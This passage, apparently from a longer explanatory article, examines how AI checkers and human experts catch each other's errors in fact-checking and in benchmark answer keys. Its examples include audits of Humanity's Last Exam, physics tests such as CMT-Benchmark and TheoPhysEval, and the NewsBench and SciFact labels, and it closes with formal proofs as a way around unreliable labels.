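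The specialists accepted 80% of the correct objections and 17% of the mistaken ones. The AI alone was right on 104 claims, or 72.7%, so the combination beat both the AI and the specialists on these claims. This complementarity was possible because the two made different mistakes. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the 15 or so expected if their errors had been independent. The audit could not help with those 16 because the AI raised no objection.

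### Other explanations for the rise to 90.9%

The scores are hard to interpret because most of the test claims were false. A reviewer who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, more than the specialists scored in round 0 or round 1. The reports themselves contained mostly true claims. Apart from the planted errors, only 27% of the test set's claims were unsupported, according to the final labels. Someone who tends to trust a report will therefore do badly on the hidden test and much better on ordinary claims. If the specialists initially judged all 23 true test claims correctly, their score of 60.8% means they missed 47% of the planted errors. With the same error rates, they would have judged about 87% of claims correctly in the ordinary mix, so 60.8% is a poor estimate of how often they are right about a typical claim.

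The mix of true and false claims also means specialists could have raised their scores just by becoming more suspicious. That can't be the whole explanation, because rejecting every claim would have given them only 120 right verdicts, and they reached 130. Even if they accepted all 23 true claims, they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors by the end, compared with at most 87 at the start. But they could have wrongly rejected up to 13 of the true claims, so the final score is little evidence of how often they raised false alarms.

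Repeated exposure may explain part of the rise. The specialists returned to the same claims in each round, and no comparison group rechecked them without AI. Even an objection without reasons would have shown them which claims to recheck. They may also have had too little time at first. The whole project, including a separate set of computer science reports, took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds, although a difficult claim can take hours. But the specialists had reported high confidence in their first verdicts, so without the objections they would have had little reason to recheck the wrong ones.

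Huang and colleagues also calculated that accuracy after the last round would have been 76.2% if the specialists had reviewed a random quarter of the disputes, and 89.5% if they had reviewed a random three quarters. The calculation shows how much auditing the method needs, but it reuses the specialists' actual decisions, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's evidence from the effect of a second look.

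An experiment that could separate them would give half the specialists the AI's evidence and tell the other half only which claims to recheck. It would also need a more even mix of true and false claims, and errors that models had made on their own.

It is also unclear whether the auditor has to be a person. When AI agents audited one another's verdicts, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's own in every pairing. A weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence available to the auditor matters more than the auditor's skill.

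### Experts who apply different standards

Experts may also disagree about what counts as true even when they agree on the evidence. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If each expert called a fifth of the claims false, two experts would disagree on about one claim in five. Agreement was higher, at 0.72, on whether an answer was politically neutral, which might seem a more subjective question.

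The experts' recorded reasons showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to judge a claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can read the same speeches and disagree about whether enough governments said this and whether they said it openly. The experts were told to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, but that still left room for judgment. More senior experts settled the disagreements, which gave each disputed claim a single label without making the claim clearer.

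An AI judge with web access reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against these labels. Most of its disagreements with the experts were over claims that it rejected and they accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 such cases and found that the AI was right or had identified a real ambiguity in 60% of them. In one case, the experts had accepted an answer stating that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. The review covered only these disagreements, so it can't show how often the AI and the experts both accepted a false claim. But it suggests that a checker could usefully point out words like "all" and "most" that a reviewer may read too generously.

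### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In the study by Xu and colleagues, online workers and GPT-5-mini both scored below 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in all. Some of the exam's difficulty comes from errors in its answer key. The exam's developers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they accepted a question for review only if leading models failed to give the expected answer. This removes easy questions but keeps questions whose expected answer is wrong.

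For example, suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. If models solve 90% of the other 950 and those questions are removed, 95 remain. The models almost never give the wrong answers in the key, so nearly all 50 faulty questions remain too. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 34%.

Expert reviewers then had to catch these errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. Using its own AI agent and independent experts, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and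 supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam with experts and AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions may have changed only the explanation that comes with an answer, so fewer than 1,143 answers may have been wrong. Experts could not agree on some of the uncertain questions, and others required expertise the team did not have. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

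A physics audit found even more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 of the exam's questions for which the official grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Physics PhD students attributed 86 of these rejections to a faulty question or answer key, four to the grading, and only eight to the model. In one case, the key gave −√2 as the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so the key was wrong. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right.

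The reviewers blamed the benchmark whenever a question or its key was faulty, even if the model was also wrong, so the 86 cases can't all be counted as right answers by the model. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review by an AI, which may have influenced them. When two people reviewed the same case from this test or three other physics tests, they agreed on the cause only 71% of the time.

The team examined only rejected answers, so it also could not find faulty questions on which the model had matched the key. Removing the 86 questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%, but removing questions that a model has failed will raise its score even if the key is right. Here, that effect alone could have raised the score to about 82%.

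The team's audit of CMT-Benchmark, a test in condensed matter physics, is more convincing because experts reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered. The experts were supposed to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They found faults in 30 questions and repaired 29, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

The labels in collections used to test fact-checkers can also be unreliable. Huang and colleagues examined 29 cases in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with a SciFact label, and in 12 of them the evidence in the collection did not support the label. One label marked as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract used as evidence reported no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but it also reported that a rare mutation was more frequent among patients. For ExpertQA, a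 collection of AI answers to experts' questions, specialists judged 30 disputed claims again without seeing the original label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

### A model that exposed errors in experts' solutions

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The team asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess, so a program could grade them without judging the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

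Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the official ones. The researchers went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. The researchers also found, after the final runs, that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the grading to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

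Here the AI helped by showing experts where to look. A specialist who has spent a day on a calculation is unlikely to repeat it without a reason, such as a different answer from the AI. This works well in physics because the specialist can recheck the calculation and find the mistake. Disagreements are also easier to notice between numerical answers than between verdicts on a vague claim, because two verdicts of "accurate" may rest on different readings of it.

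Matching answers deserve more trust when they are hard to guess. However, *PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI in theoretical physics, notes that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid. Some of the specialists had also used AI to solve their own problems, so a few of the matches could reflect a shared mistake.

### How wrong labels limit what a test can show

If 100 of 1,000 reference labels are wrong, a perfect checker will score only 90%, while a checker that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels will score 100%.

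| Checker | Claims judged correctly | Verdicts that match the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 900 |
| Makes 50 mistakes, unrelated to the labels' errors | 950 | 860 |
| Makes the same 100 mistakes as the labels | 900 | 1,000 |

A checker that shares the answer key's mistakes can score higher than a more accurate one. This matters when comparing people with AI, because the labels usually come from people. In the Google DeepMind study, ordinary reviewers matched the labels more often than the AI checker did on sentences where the checker had low confidence. Part of that advantage may not be real if the reviewers sometimes made the same mistakes as the trained fact-checkers who provided the labels. The 1.6-point gain from routing is also much smaller than the label error rates that audits have found in other datasets.

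Wrong labels in a test also make it hard to tell which of a checker's apparent errors are real. The second checker in the table disagrees with 140 labels, and in 95 of those cases the label is wrong. If it made 10 mistakes instead of 50, it would disagree with about 108 labels and be right in 99 of those cases. Label errors therefore make up a larger share of a better checker's apparent errors. This fits the finding that GPT-5.6-Sol was to blame for only eight of 98 rejected answers.

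Auditing the disagreements would correct most of these labels but would miss claims where the checker and the label are both wrong. Labels revised in this way may also favor the checker that prompted the revisions. On the final DeepFact labels, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, while the older checker SAFE scored 55.9%. DeepFact-Eval is probably better at this task, but the labels were revised partly in response to its disagreements with them, and not in response to SAFE's. Huang and colleagues recognize this risk and plan to have experts re-audit the labels when more than 5% of them have changed.

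### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a way around unreliable labels. In a *formal proof*, the author writes every step in a precise language, and a small program called a kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules. This test doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject or on the author's reliability. People can therefore accept an AI's proof that no one could check by hand, as long as they trust the kernel and the rules. When OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, the company published a formal proof with the announcement.

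People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses what they wanted to know. One of the physics questions that Ansari and colleagues audited asked whether an object on a spring could return to its resting position faster with less resistance than a certain amount. The official answer, no, would be right if the object had to settle without swinging past that position, but the question didn't include this condition. A kernel could check a proof about either version, but not whether that version was the one the question's author intended.

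Most factual claims do not follow from agreed rules. A program can check the arithmetic in "four times as much vitamin C" by confirming that 60 is four times 15, but it can't confirm that strawberries contain 60 milligrams per 100 grams, because that depends on which berries somebody measured and how well. A checker can find the measurements and compare them, but at some point a person or another model has to decide whether to believe them.
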